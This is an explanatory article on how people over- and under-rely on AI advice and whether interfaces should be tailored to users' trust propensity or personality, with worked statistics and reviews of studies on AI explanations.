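# Tailoring AI interfaces to users' personality and propensity to trust

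## What are trust calibration and a disposition to trust?

Many AI systems advise people and leave the decision to them. For example, a radiologist sees a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer sees a risk score, and accepts or rejects it. How well this works depends partly on the AI's accuracy and partly on whether people follow its advice in the right cases. People differ a good deal in this, and some researchers in human-computer interaction have proposed tailoring the interface, which means giving users different versions of it based on something measured about them. Designers could measure each user's readiness to trust technology or liking for hard thinking, for instance, and choose explanations, displays of uncertainty or enforced pauses to suit.

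In a hypothetical clinic, two doctors, Adler and Brandt, use the same diagnostic AI, which is right in 80 of every 100 cases. Adler accepts every diagnosis and Brandt accepts none. After seeing the usage logs, a designer considers giving them different screens. Adler's would add a pause and show some reasons why the diagnosis might be wrong, while Brandt's would show the evidence for it.

Real doctors vary almost as much as these invented ones. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. Of the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected all of the wrong advice. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the shares were 42% and 17%. These figures cover only bad advice. We would also need to see how the physicians responded to good advice to tell whether those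 who resisted the bad advice were checking it carefully or, like Brandt, would have rejected good advice too.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice, whatever they believe about it. The distinction comes from research on aviation, shipping and factory control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that most later work cites, begins with two examples. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers.

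*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives an older definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, one step before intention in a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Reliance is the behaviour, and many things can keep trust from leading to it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or may trust their own skill more.

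People can also rely on AI they don't fully trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. For this reason, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, object to studies that measure trust by the share of AI-written code a programmer accepts. Many programmers distrust the accuracy of these tools but use them anyway.

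### Counting the errors

Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. Suppose a third doctor, Dr Costa, sees the same 100 cases and must decide in each whether a disease is present.

| | Costa accepts | Costa rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (80 cases) | 60 | 20 |
| AI is wrong (20 cases) | 5 | 15 |

The simplest formulas are:

Overreliance = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

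Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 20 ÷ 80 = 25%

Adler has an overreliance rate of 100% and an underreliance rate of 0%, while Brandt's rates are 0% and 100%. Costa's overall acceptance rate of 65% is much less informative than these two measures, because a doctor who accepted 65 diagnoses at random would have the same acceptance rate, with overreliance of about 65% and underreliance of about 35%.

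Studies do not agree on what to divide by. Most experiments ask people for their own answer first, then show the AI's and let them revise. Say that Costa had already reached the AI's answer in 50 of the cases where it was right and 2 of those where it was wrong. That leaves 48 disagreements. She switched to the AI's answer in 10 of the 30 where it was right and 3 of the 18 where it was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, count only disagreements, and take the cases of right and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, list formulas that divide both errors by all the disagreements together. Nothing in Costa's behaviour changes, but her scores do:

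| Cases in the denominator | Overreliance | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice, or all right advice | 5/20 = 25% | 20/80 = 25% |
| Wrong or right advice that contradicted her first answer | 3/18 = 17% | 20/30 = 67% |
| All disagreements | 3/48 = 6% | 20/48 = 42% |

The middle row is arguably the best measure of reliance, because someone who already agreed with the AI has not relied on it. Some studies report the same information as success rates rather than error rates. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses "relative AI reliance", the share of a person's wrong first answers that they correct when the AI is right, and "relative self-reliance", the share of right first answers that they keep when the AI is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, these equal 100% minus the middle row's underreliance and overreliance, respectively, so Costa scores 33% and 83%. Percentages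 from two experiments are comparable only if their denominators match.

### Calibration, and why more trust is not the aim

Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches what the system can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. They also describe resolution, which is how far trust rises and falls with capability. If an AI is right 95% of the time on common rashes and 60% on rare ones, a doctor who expects 80% accuracy on both is about right on average, but the doctor's trust has no resolution.

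Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, expresses a similar distinction for reliance. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice, and let z convert a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well a person can tell right advice from wrong, and a d′ of zero means they can't tell at all. The second, c, is the person's threshold for accepting any advice. It is positive for someone reluctant to accept advice and negative for someone who accepts it readily. Costa, with H at 75% and F at 25%, has a d′ of about 1.35 and a c of zero. Adler and Brandt each treat right and wrong advice alike, so both have a d′ of zero and differ only in threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When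 AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and blanket suspicion as one too strict.

Real users tend to have both problems. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a c of roughly 0.6, which means they were also reluctant to take either.

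An interface that only raises trust lowers users' threshold for accepting advice, so they accept more of both the good and the bad. This reduces underreliance but increases overreliance, which might help Brandt but can't help Adler. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) therefore reject higher trust as a goal in itself and ask whether people's trust ratings track the system's performance on the cases they have seen. By this standard, an explanation can succeed even if it lowers users' trust by exposing the AI's mistakes.

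Adler, who accepts the AI's advice without thinking about it, ends up right in 80 cases. Costa, who tells good advice from bad fairly well, ends up right in only 75, because she catches 15 of the AI's errors but rejects 20 of its correct answers. When the AI is accurate enough, blind acceptance can beat imperfect judgement, and it will look better in a study that reports only final accuracy. Costa's approach is still better if catching a bad diagnosis matters at least a third more than losing a good one. Adler also provides no check on the AI, which is a problem for a clinic that employs doctors to do that.

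These calculations require a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, describe a hiker who asks an AI which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips and is hurt. The hiker's trust matched the AI's ability to judge distance, but distance turned out to be the wrong criterion. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense where the options and goals are fixed and the right answer is knowable, and that researchers have applied it well beyond such cases. Experiments with yes-or-no diagnoses meet these conditions, but open-ended advice about a career or a treatment plan often does not.

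### Traits and states

One possible reason Adler and Brandt differ is trust propensity, also called dispositional trust, which is a person's general tendency to trust technology before they have experience of a particular system. The idea began with trust between people. Mayer and colleagues proposed that propensity is a stable trait that determines how much someone trusts another party before having any information about them. Lee and See applied this to machines, adding that the trait matters most when a situation is ambiguous and less as the person gains experience.

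*Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) summarises Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review of trust in automation, which divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is the tendency to trust that a person brings to any system. Situational trust depends on the context. Learned trust comes from past and present experience with the system. A person's trust state is how much they trust a particular system at a given moment. It reflects all three layers, so it can change within minutes while dispositional trust stays the same.

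Gibson and colleagues measured both in one experiment. Forty-nine students lent money over six rounds to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who ran a virtual maze and promised to pay them back. The partner kept the promise for three rounds and then paid back too little. The students rated their trust on 11 items after every round. Trust rose by about 0.27 points a round, then dropped by about 1.06 at the first underpayment. About 57% of the variation in ratings was between people. The rest was within the same person from one round to the next, which a trait score fixed before the first round could not have captured directly.

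A person's trust at a given moment can be associated with large differences in reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors rate their trust in a simulated AI after each of 30 diagnoses. The doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Researchers usually measure these traits with questionnaires in which respondents rate how far they agree with each statement. For trust propensity, Gibson and colleagues used an eight-item scale about trusting other people, with statements such as "Most experts tell the truth about the limits of their knowledge," while Ventura and colleagues used three items about AI systems. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier work that found items predict trust in a technology better when they relate more closely to it.

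Three other traits come up often in research on tailoring:

- **The Big Five** are the standard personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well short descriptions fit them, on forms that run from ten items to 240. A tendency to trust others counts as one facet of agreeableness and has a ten-item scale of its own.
- **Need for Cognition** is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. A common form has 18 statements, for instance about preferring complex problems to simple ones.
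- **Actively open-minded thinking** is how willing a person is to consider evidence and opinions against their own view. Its items ask, among other things, whether people should take into account evidence that goes against their beliefs.

A score on such a scale measures a person's disposition to trust only roughly. When people retook Rotter's Interpersonal Trust Scale, a long-established measure, after seven months, their two scores correlated at 0.56, according to Lee and See. The first score therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in the second.

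The older evidence does not show that trusting people are the ones who overrely. Lee and See report that people with a high propensity to trust others are no more gullible than the rest, and that in one study they were better at predicting who would prove trustworthy. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 19% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest, as an untested guess, that trusting people may adjust their trust more readily to what a machine can do. If they are right, a designer who takes a high propensity score as the sign of an Adler will often slow down the wrong doctor.

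### What a designer can vary

Explanations give reasons for the AI's output. In a study by Ventura and colleagues, participants who judged an AI's assessments of skin lesions saw a saliency map, a picture of the lesion that highlights the areas that most influenced the result. An explanation can also be in words, and it can argue for or against the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason use both kinds.

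Uncertainty displays show how likely the output is to be right. The simplest is a line such as "AI Confidence: 85%" under the answer. The skin-lesion panel had a separate reliability score for how closely an image resembled the model's training images, so a melanoma score of 98 out of 100 could appear beside a reliability score of 11. Such a display is useful only if its number is higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well than with a more accurate AI whose confidence does not. A tailored version might show the number only to users whose trust-propensity score is on one side of a cut-off.

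Friction, or cognitive forcing, slows users down or makes them think before they accept advice. The interface might delay the "accept" button for a few seconds, or ask for the user's own diagnosis before showing the AI's. This takes time and effort, so the trait designers have most often considered when using friction is Need for Cognition.

Any of the three can affect the threshold or discrimination. Pausing to look at the scan again may help Adler spot a bad diagnosis. But if the pause only makes him warier, he will reject more diagnoses, both good and bad, and start to make the same kind of errors as Brandt.

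## When would tailoring to a trait beat one good design for everyone?

A pause before the "accept" button may help Adler more than Brandt, but both doctors should get it if it helps Brandt even slightly and has no drawbacks. They need different screens only if the best design for Adler is not the best one for Brandt.

Statisticians call this pattern a crossover interaction. On a graph of users' accuracy against their trust propensity, each design has its own line. If the lines cross, the best design depends on the user. If one line is always highest, everyone should get that design, even if it helps some people far more than others. Trust propensity is a moderator in both cases, since it changes the size or direction of a design's effect, but it is worth measuring only when the lines cross.

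### The value of tailoring

For a designer who knows which group every user belongs to, the gain is:

Value of tailoring = average of each group's best result − result of the best single design

The average weights each group by its share of the users. In an invented example, half the users are highly trusting and half are less trusting, and the designer has tested two designs on both groups, measuring the percentage of decisions that users get right.

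| | Plain explanation | Forced pause | Group's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly trusting half | 70% | 76% | 76% |
| Less trusting half | 78% | 74% | 78% |
| All users | 74% | 75% | 77% |

The best single design is the forced pause, at 75%. Perfect tailoring gives 77%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Getting the right design makes a difference of 6 points for highly trusting users and 4 points for the others, but the highly trusting half already has its best design when everyone gets the pause. Tailoring therefore helps only the other half, so the average gain is 2 points. If nine users in ten were highly trusting, tailoring would add just 0.4 points.

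Now suppose the less trusting users scored 79% with the pause instead of 74%. The pause would still help one group much more than the other, by 6 points compared with 1, but tailoring would add nothing because both groups would do best with the pause. Everyone should get it, for an average of 77.5%.

The result also depends on which single designs the designer considers. If a better-written explanation scored 77% in both groups, it would match perfect tailoring without anyone filling in a questionnaire.

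A treatment that helps one group and does nothing for the other is an apparent exception. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, a review of research on matching teaching to students, accept that sorting people can be worthwhile in this case. This applies to friction because it takes up users' time. If the pause left the less trusting half at 78%, a clinic that cared only about accuracy could give it to everyone. A clinic that also cared about the delay would want to spare the users who gained nothing from the pause. The lines do then cross, provided the score on the graph includes a penalty for the delay.

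### Sorting errors

No designer can see directly who belongs in which group. A questionnaire, or a few test cases with known answers, will put some people in the wrong one. Let q be the probability of sorting a user correctly, and assume it is the same in both groups. Then the invented figures give:

Highly trusting users: 76q + 70(1 − q) = 70 + 6q

Less trusting users: 78q + 74(1 − q) = 74 + 4q

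Average: 72 + 5q

Giving everyone the pause yields 75%, so tailoring does better only if q is above 0.6. Sorting users by coin toss would yield 74.5%.

A questionnaire's accuracy at sorting depends on r, the correlation between its scores and the disposition that actually determines which design suits a user. If the two have a joint normal distribution and the designer splits both at the median, then

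q = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This follows from the standard result that the chance of both variables lying above their medians is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). The chance that both lie below is the same, so q is twice that.

| Correlation (r) | Sorted correctly (q) | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.532 | 74.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.597 | 74.98% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 75.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.747 | 75.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.856 | 76.3% |

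With a correlation of 0.3, tailoring falls just short of breaking even. Rotter's trust scale gives a rough idea of how high the correlation could be. Its scores correlated at 0.56 over seven months. If all the change between the two tests was noise, the scores would correlate with the stable disposition behind them at about 0.75, the square root of 0.56. If that general disposition to trust other people fully decided which screen suited a user, tailoring would reach about 75.9%, less than half of the possible gain. The correlation could also be negative, if Lee and See's guess is right and trusting people are the ones who don't need the pause. At −0.3, tailoring would give 74.0%, one point worse than giving everyone the pause.

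The most important of the example's simplifications probably makes tailoring look worse than it is. The example assumes that the better design switches at the median, so a user just above it gains as much from the pause as the most trusting user. More likely, the advantage grows gradually with trust. If it grows linearly and the group averages stay the same, a median split gives 74.5 + 2.5r, and tailoring breaks even at a correlation of only 0.2. Sorting errors do less harm in this case because most of them involve people near the median, who do about equally well with either design.

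The median is also a poor place to divide users when the score is weak. With the original figures and a correlation of 0.3, the designer should give the plain explanation only to the lowest-scoring fifth or so. This works better than giving everyone the pause, but only by about 0.1 points.

Other assumptions in the calculation favour tailoring. It treats the four averages in the table as known, but a designer would have to estimate them from an experiment and might get the direction of a difference wrong. It also leaves out the cost of the questionnaire and of maintaining two interfaces, and assumes that people answer honestly.

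### Aptitudes, personality and learning styles

Psychologists looked for crossovers long before anyone proposed them for AI interfaces. In 1957 Lee Cronbach called for research on what became known as aptitude-treatment interactions, in which the best way to teach or treat people depends on their abilities or other characteristics. He and Richard Snow published a handbook on the subject in 1977. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence*, a history of intelligence research, describes the book as "full of null results". Cronbach and Snow thought many of the experiments had been too short and had used inadequate methods.

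Later experiments found some crossovers. The most popular hypothesis was that able students learn more when teachers leave them to work things out, while less able students need more structure. Pashler and colleagues describe a 1989 study of fourth-grade fractions lessons that found this pattern, but only on the harder problems. In a 1980 study of ninth-grade social studies, by contrast, able students did better on multiple-choice questions after conventional lectures, and less able students did better after researching a historical question or debating a public issue. Other studies found no interaction with ability at all.

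Pashler and colleagues found weaker evidence for tailoring to personality. Most of it concerned locus of control, which is how far people believe their successes and failures result from their own actions. Students who held this belief tended to learn better with less guidance, and other students with more. Pashler and colleagues call the evidence modest. In one set of three experiments on mathematics teaching, only one interaction was statistically significant, and it had disappeared by a second test several weeks later.

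Crossovers seem easier to find when the user characteristic is closely connected to the task. Pashler and colleagues point to many studies in which the best form of teaching depended on what students already knew. In one version of this, called the expertise reversal effect, support that helps beginners hinders experts. Tetzlaff and colleagues found 60 studies of the effect for a recent meta-analysis, according to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. This makes tailoring to trust propensity or the Big Five look slightly less promising, because those traits are among the user characteristics least connected to the task.

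Learning styles are the best-known attempt at tailoring, and they show that tailoring can become popular without good evidence that it works. The usual claim is that "visual learners" should get pictures and "auditory learners" should get speech. Pashler and colleagues found a thriving market in tests and teacher training based on this idea, and they cite a review that counted 71 different schemes for classifying learners. People do have preferences, and their answers are fairly stable. But when Pashler and colleagues searched for experiments in which the best method for one style differed from the best method for another, they found only one that arguably qualified. That study tested 324 gifted students, but used only 112 of them to check whether matching helped, and removed outliers without explaining why. In a better experiment, Massa and Mayer (2006) tried nearly 20 measures of whether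 people were visual or verbal learners, and found no advantage in matching help screens to any of them.

Pashler and colleagues added that many versions of the idea remain untested. Since then, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024), in *Is it really a neuromyth?*, have pooled 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that students learned more when the teaching matched their style than when it didn't, by about 0.3 standard deviations. But the crossover that would favor tailoring, where matching helps at least two styles, appeared on only 11 of the 42 learning measures (26%), even counting any positive difference, however small. If matching did nothing, and each group's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, both differences in a two-style study would be positive 25% of the time by chance.

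Many of the studies also left out the people who were hardest to classify, though an interface has to show something to them too. One study kept 41 adults and excluded 53 whose preferences were too evenly balanced, and another kept 34 children and excluded 73.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger conclude that the benefits of matching instruction to learning styles are too small and infrequent to justify widespread use, partly because one design for everyone can do better. For example, when a lesson includes pictures, letting students hear the words instead of reading them improves learning by about 0.7 standard deviations, without first testing their learning styles.

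### What different studies can show

Of the studies of tailoring, correlational ones tell a designer the least. They might show that people with high trust propensity accept more wrong advice, but not which design would help them. Research on learning styles shows the danger of relying on such studies. *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (Education Research Report, 2025) summarises Hattie and O'Leary's review of 17 meta-analyses. Correlational studies found an average correlation of 0.24, equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations, but studies that tested matching teaching to learning styles found a difference of 0.04. Hattie and O'Leary argue that the correlational studies often confused learning styles with learning strategies.

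A moderation study is more useful. The researcher randomly assigns users to designs, measures a trait, and checks whether the designs' effects vary with it. If one design is best at every level of the trait, the designer doesn't need to tailor to that trait. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, caution about samples that cover a narrow range of the trait. A design that is best at every level of trust found among university students, for example, might not be best for people who are much more or less trusting.

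Moderation is harder to interpret without random assignment. In *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics*, Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026) report that students generally got better grades when they took heavier course loads, unless they were low in both conscientiousness and neuroticism. They suggest that advisers recommend lighter loads to students low in both traits. But the students chose their own loads, so the pattern doesn't show what would happen if an adviser chose for them. Borchers and colleagues want designers to use personality much more, but they acknowledge that no study in their field has yet specified a trait in advance, adapted the support to it and tested the result.

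Comparing a tailored version with a generic one tests tailoring itself. In *The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents*, five of eight studies found better outcomes from personalised than from standardised treatment, though two of the five found this only in a subgroup. But the tailored version may be better for reasons unrelated to fit. Its designers may have put more work into it, or people may try harder because they believe it was made for them. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger describe an experiment in which researchers gave students false learning-styles test results. The students did better with materials that matched the false result, while matching their real result made no difference.

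Comparing against a deliberately mismatched version deals with some of these problems. Both groups of users get a screen chosen by their trait score, and the only difference is whether that screen is supposed to suit them. This isolates the effect of fit, but it doesn't show that anyone should tailor. Take the version of the example in which the less trusting users score 78% with the explanation and 79% with the pause. A designer who thinks only trusting people need the pause would get 77% from matching and 74.5% from mismatching. Matching comes out 2.5 points ahead, but giving everyone the pause would have produced 77.5%. Something similar happened in one of the studies that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled. Students who pictured a set of statements remembered more than students who thought about how the statements sounded, whatever their learning style. Matching therefore appeared to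 help visual learners enormously and harm auditory learners just as much, because picturing the statements was the better method for both.

Only a comparison with the best single design answers the designer's question. With the original invented figures, the choice of comparison changes the apparent benefit a good deal:

| Tailored version compared with | Advantage if all users are sorted correctly | Advantage if 60% are |
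|---|---|---|
| Deliberately mismatched designs | 5 points | 1 point |
| Plain explanation for everyone | 3 points | 1 point |
| Forced pause for everyone | 2 points | 0 points |

With 60% of users sorted correctly, tailoring is useless, but a researcher who ran either of the easier comparisons would report a success.

### How many people a study needs

Interactions are usually harder to detect than average effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people are split into two equal groups, and half of each group sees each design. The estimated average effect is the difference between two means, each based on N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. The estimated interaction is the difference between the two groups' effects. It involves four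 means, each based on N/4 people, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N.

Interactions also tend to be smaller than average effects. Gelman considers half the size a reasonable guess, as when a treatment adds 25 points in one group and 15 in the other. Detecting an effect half as large with an error twice as large takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting this interaction. If the interaction was statistically significant, the estimate would on average be more than three times too high.

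Some researchers find that a design has a significant effect among trusting users but not among the rest, and conclude that trust matters. This is a mistake, because they haven't tested the difference between the groups. The statistics blog Data Colada lists it among the reasons so many small interaction studies appear to work. Data Colada calculates that if a first study of an effect used 100 people, a study to show that some moderator reduces the effect by 70% needs 800. Few experiments have come close to that number. Cronbach and Snow recommended about 100 people per treatment, and Smith and Sechrest describe a typical psychotherapy trial as having 116 people for four conditions.

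Gelman's factor of 16 doesn't apply to a large crossover. In the invented example, the pause raises accuracy by 6 points for more trusting users and lowers it by 4 for less trusting users, so the average effect is 1 point and the interaction is 10. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 125 people for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. Showing that the pause harms less trusting users, which would justify giving them a different design, takes about 200 of those users.

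Testing the finished product is much harder, because sorting errors remove most of the gain. With a correlation of 0.5 between questionnaire and disposition, tailoring beats giving everyone the pause by a third of a point. A trial that randomly assigned users to one or the other would need about 28,000 people. Recruiting only people with low scores could reduce this to about 7,000, since high scorers get the pause either way. So if a trial with a few hundred participants finds no benefit, it can't rule out a gain of this size, though a gain this small might not justify the questionnaire.

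## Do users' traits change how they respond to AI explanations?

It makes sense to check whether traits affect how people respond to existing explanations before writing different ones for different people. Some researchers have shown everyone the same explanation and looked at who understood it, trusted it or relied on it sensibly. Others have run moderation studies, in which they assigned several explanations at random. Researchers did not tailor explanations to participants in either kind of study.

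### One explanation for everyone

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) asked 149 people to check the work of an AI that labels internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. Participants imagined that they worked for a social media company, and had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could. For each comment, they saw the AI's label, its confidence, and a bar chart showing the weights of the ten words that had most influenced the label. In one comment about political correctness, "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.03. Participants could correct the label, change a word's weight or add words that the AI had missed.

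Before the task, participants took a ten-item Big Five test, with two items per trait, and rated their experience with AI. Nimmo and colleagues then looked at four outcomes: how actively participants looked for the AI's mistakes, how much they trusted the AI, how well they thought they understood it, and how well they actually understood it. A 12-question test, scored out of 15, measured actual understanding.

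Few characteristics mattered. Gender, experience with AI, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism predicted none of the four outcomes. Scores on the 15-point test of actual understanding were about 0.55 points lower for each extra decade of age and about 0.47 points lower for each extra point of openness on a seven-point scale. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in these scores. More open participants also trusted the system less, but the statistical model that produced this result was not significant overall. Nimmo and colleagues found the result so counter-intuitive that they suspected a problem with the personality test, which measures openness less reliably than longer tests do.

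They concluded that lay users may be more alike than different, and asked whether personalised explanation was a "rabbit hole". But their study was correlational, so it shows which users did well with highlighted words, not which type of explanation would suit each user.

Finding that a trait has no effect in such a study also doesn't rule out a crossover. For example, trusting and less trusting users might both get 74% of decisions right with highlighted words, while a written argument would raise one group to 80% and lower the other to 68%. A study that used only highlighted words would find no difference between the groups. The outcomes also don't measure calibration. The understanding test included questions about how to use the interface, and someone could get full marks on it and still accept every wrong label.

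Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I'm Me*, tried to fix some of these weaknesses. They also ended up with 149 people, but gave them a 44-item personality test and a ten-question test of what they knew about machine learning. They also recorded participants' decisions before showing them any AI advice. Participants used 1994 US census data to judge whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same eight again with the AI's prediction and a chart of how much each fact, such as education or working hours, had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers didn't tell participants that the cases were the same. They had chosen borderline cases, and the AI was right about only four of the eight, compared with about 88% of the full dataset.

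Participants changed about a third of their answers in the second round. In 22% of cases they made what Khadar and colleagues call an error of reliance, either switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one or keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right.

The main analysis assumed that each extra point on a trait has the same effect. When it included all the user characteristics together, none of the Big Five predicted any of the five outcomes. The clearest result was that each extra correct answer on the machine-learning test was associated with 0.1 points more confidence in the AI, on a scale from 0 to 6. This does not suggest good calibration, because the AI performed no better than chance.

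Khadar and colleagues then fitted more flexible models, in which a trait's effect could follow a curve or depend on a person's experience. Several traits now seemed to matter. As conscientiousness increased, the change in people's confidence rose sharply, dipped, and then rose slightly. The effect of neuroticism on the change in people's trust depended on how many hours they had spent on machine learning.

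Khadar and colleagues call these findings exploratory, and the findings should be treated as little more than that. The five largest models contained 14 terms each, or 70 in total, so we would expect three or four to be significant by chance, and twelve were. Probably not all twelve are noise, but half concern only gender, education or experience, and Khadar and colleagues did not test any of the curves on new participants.

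The flexible models predicted people's attitudes better than their behavior. They explained 21% to 26% of the variation in confidence in the AI and in changes in trust and confidence, but only 0.2% of the variation in the share of answers people changed. For errors of reliance, the figure was slightly below zero after adjusting for the number of terms in the model.

This doesn't show that traits have no effect on reliance, because eight decisions per person are too few to measure it well. If every participant had the same 22% chance of an error in each case, their scores would still differ by luck, with a standard deviation of

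√(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.15

The actual standard deviation was 0.14. The scores therefore provide no evidence that some participants were more prone to these errors than others, so there was nothing for a personality test to predict. Khadar and colleagues suspect that some people answered at random because the cases were so hard.

The error score also adds overreliance and underreliance together, so a trait that only made people readier to accept advice could increase one and reduce the other, leaving the total unchanged. Such a trait should still have predicted how often people changed their answers, but none did.

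### Random assignment to different explanations

In Cau and Spano (2025), *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One randomly chosen group had no AI, and another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of that plus an explanation, which took one of these forms:

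- three similar applications and what the AI had predicted for them
- a chart of how much each attribute of the application had counted for or against it
- an if-then rule that covered the case
- three altered versions of the application that would have changed the AI's answer, known as counterfactuals.

Cau and Spano's study used eight loan decisions, and the AI was right about five of them. They measured Need for Cognition with six items and divided people at the median. They expected the higher-scoring half to benefit more from the explanations, and so to decide more accurately and find the task easier. But the two halves were almost equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the task about equally difficult (p = 0.47). Using people's full scores instead of two groups did not change these results.

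High scorers were not detectably more accurate than low scorers, and a large advantage is unlikely because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 percentage points less accurate to about 6 points more accurate. The two groups also used the screen in a similar way. Cau and Spano had predicted that people who dislike effortful thinking would care more about the AI's answer than about the explanation, but both groups ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second and the AI's prediction and statistics last.

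However, these tests compare high and low scorers across all the explanations combined, so they don't show whether, say, counterfactuals suited one group and charts the other. Cau and Spano still recommend tailoring explanation styles to personality traits, but these results don't support that.

A second analysis of some of the same data did produce a crossover. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, combined the loan study with an experiment on screening job applicants, for a total of 242 people. They compared local explanations, which show how much each attribute contributed to the decision at hand, with model-centric ones, which describe the rules or general behaviour of the model. They then looked at cases in which the AI was wrong and had reported low confidence. The approximate share of this bad advice that people accepted was:

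| | Model-centric explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low Need for Cognition | 28% | 11% |
| High Need for Cognition | 17% | 24% |

Local explanations seemed to help people who don't enjoy effortful thinking but mislead people who do. Cau and Spano suggest that the second group may have engaged more deeply with the explanation and convinced themselves that the AI's answer was right.

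This pattern would justify tailoring, but the evidence for it is thin. The interaction is based on 133 decisions and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The estimated odds ratio is about 5, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.1 to 25. The improvement among low scorers is not significant on its own (p = 0.10). Only one of the eight loan applications combined a wrong prediction with low confidence, so the loan half of the finding could reflect a peculiarity of that application or its chart. The acceptance rates are also uncertain. For the hiring task, the published regression coefficients imply that low scorers accepted 81% of the bad advice with a model-centric explanation and 62% with a local one, while high scorers accepted 67% and 80%, respectively.

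Even if the crossover is real, it may not justify two designs. An interface can adapt to the AI's confidence but not to whether its advice is right, so it has to use the same type of explanation for good and bad low-confidence advice. When low-confidence advice was right, local explanations raised the share that people accepted from about 49% to 59%. If that holds for high scorers too, and the AI's low-confidence answers are right half the time, then high scorers would gain about 9 points on the good advice and lose 7 on the bad. They would do slightly better overall with local explanations, and low scorers clearly would too, so everyone should get the same screen.

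Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The Drawback of Insight*, reported that personality changes how people respond to explained advice. In their study, 224 people looked at 60 blurred photos of objects, each labelled by a simulated AI, and rated their agreement with each label on a seven-point scale. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." Another saw an empty explanation, which said it was a trophy because it looked like one. The third saw a meaningful explanation, which mentioned a gold-coloured cup and a white square base. The AI labelled 48 of the 60 photos correctly.

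More neurotic participants agreed more with the AI when it gave no explanation, and so did those who found everyday technology harder to use. The effects were small. With each extra point of neuroticism, a meaningful explanation reduced agreement by a further 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. Conscientiousness made no significant difference.

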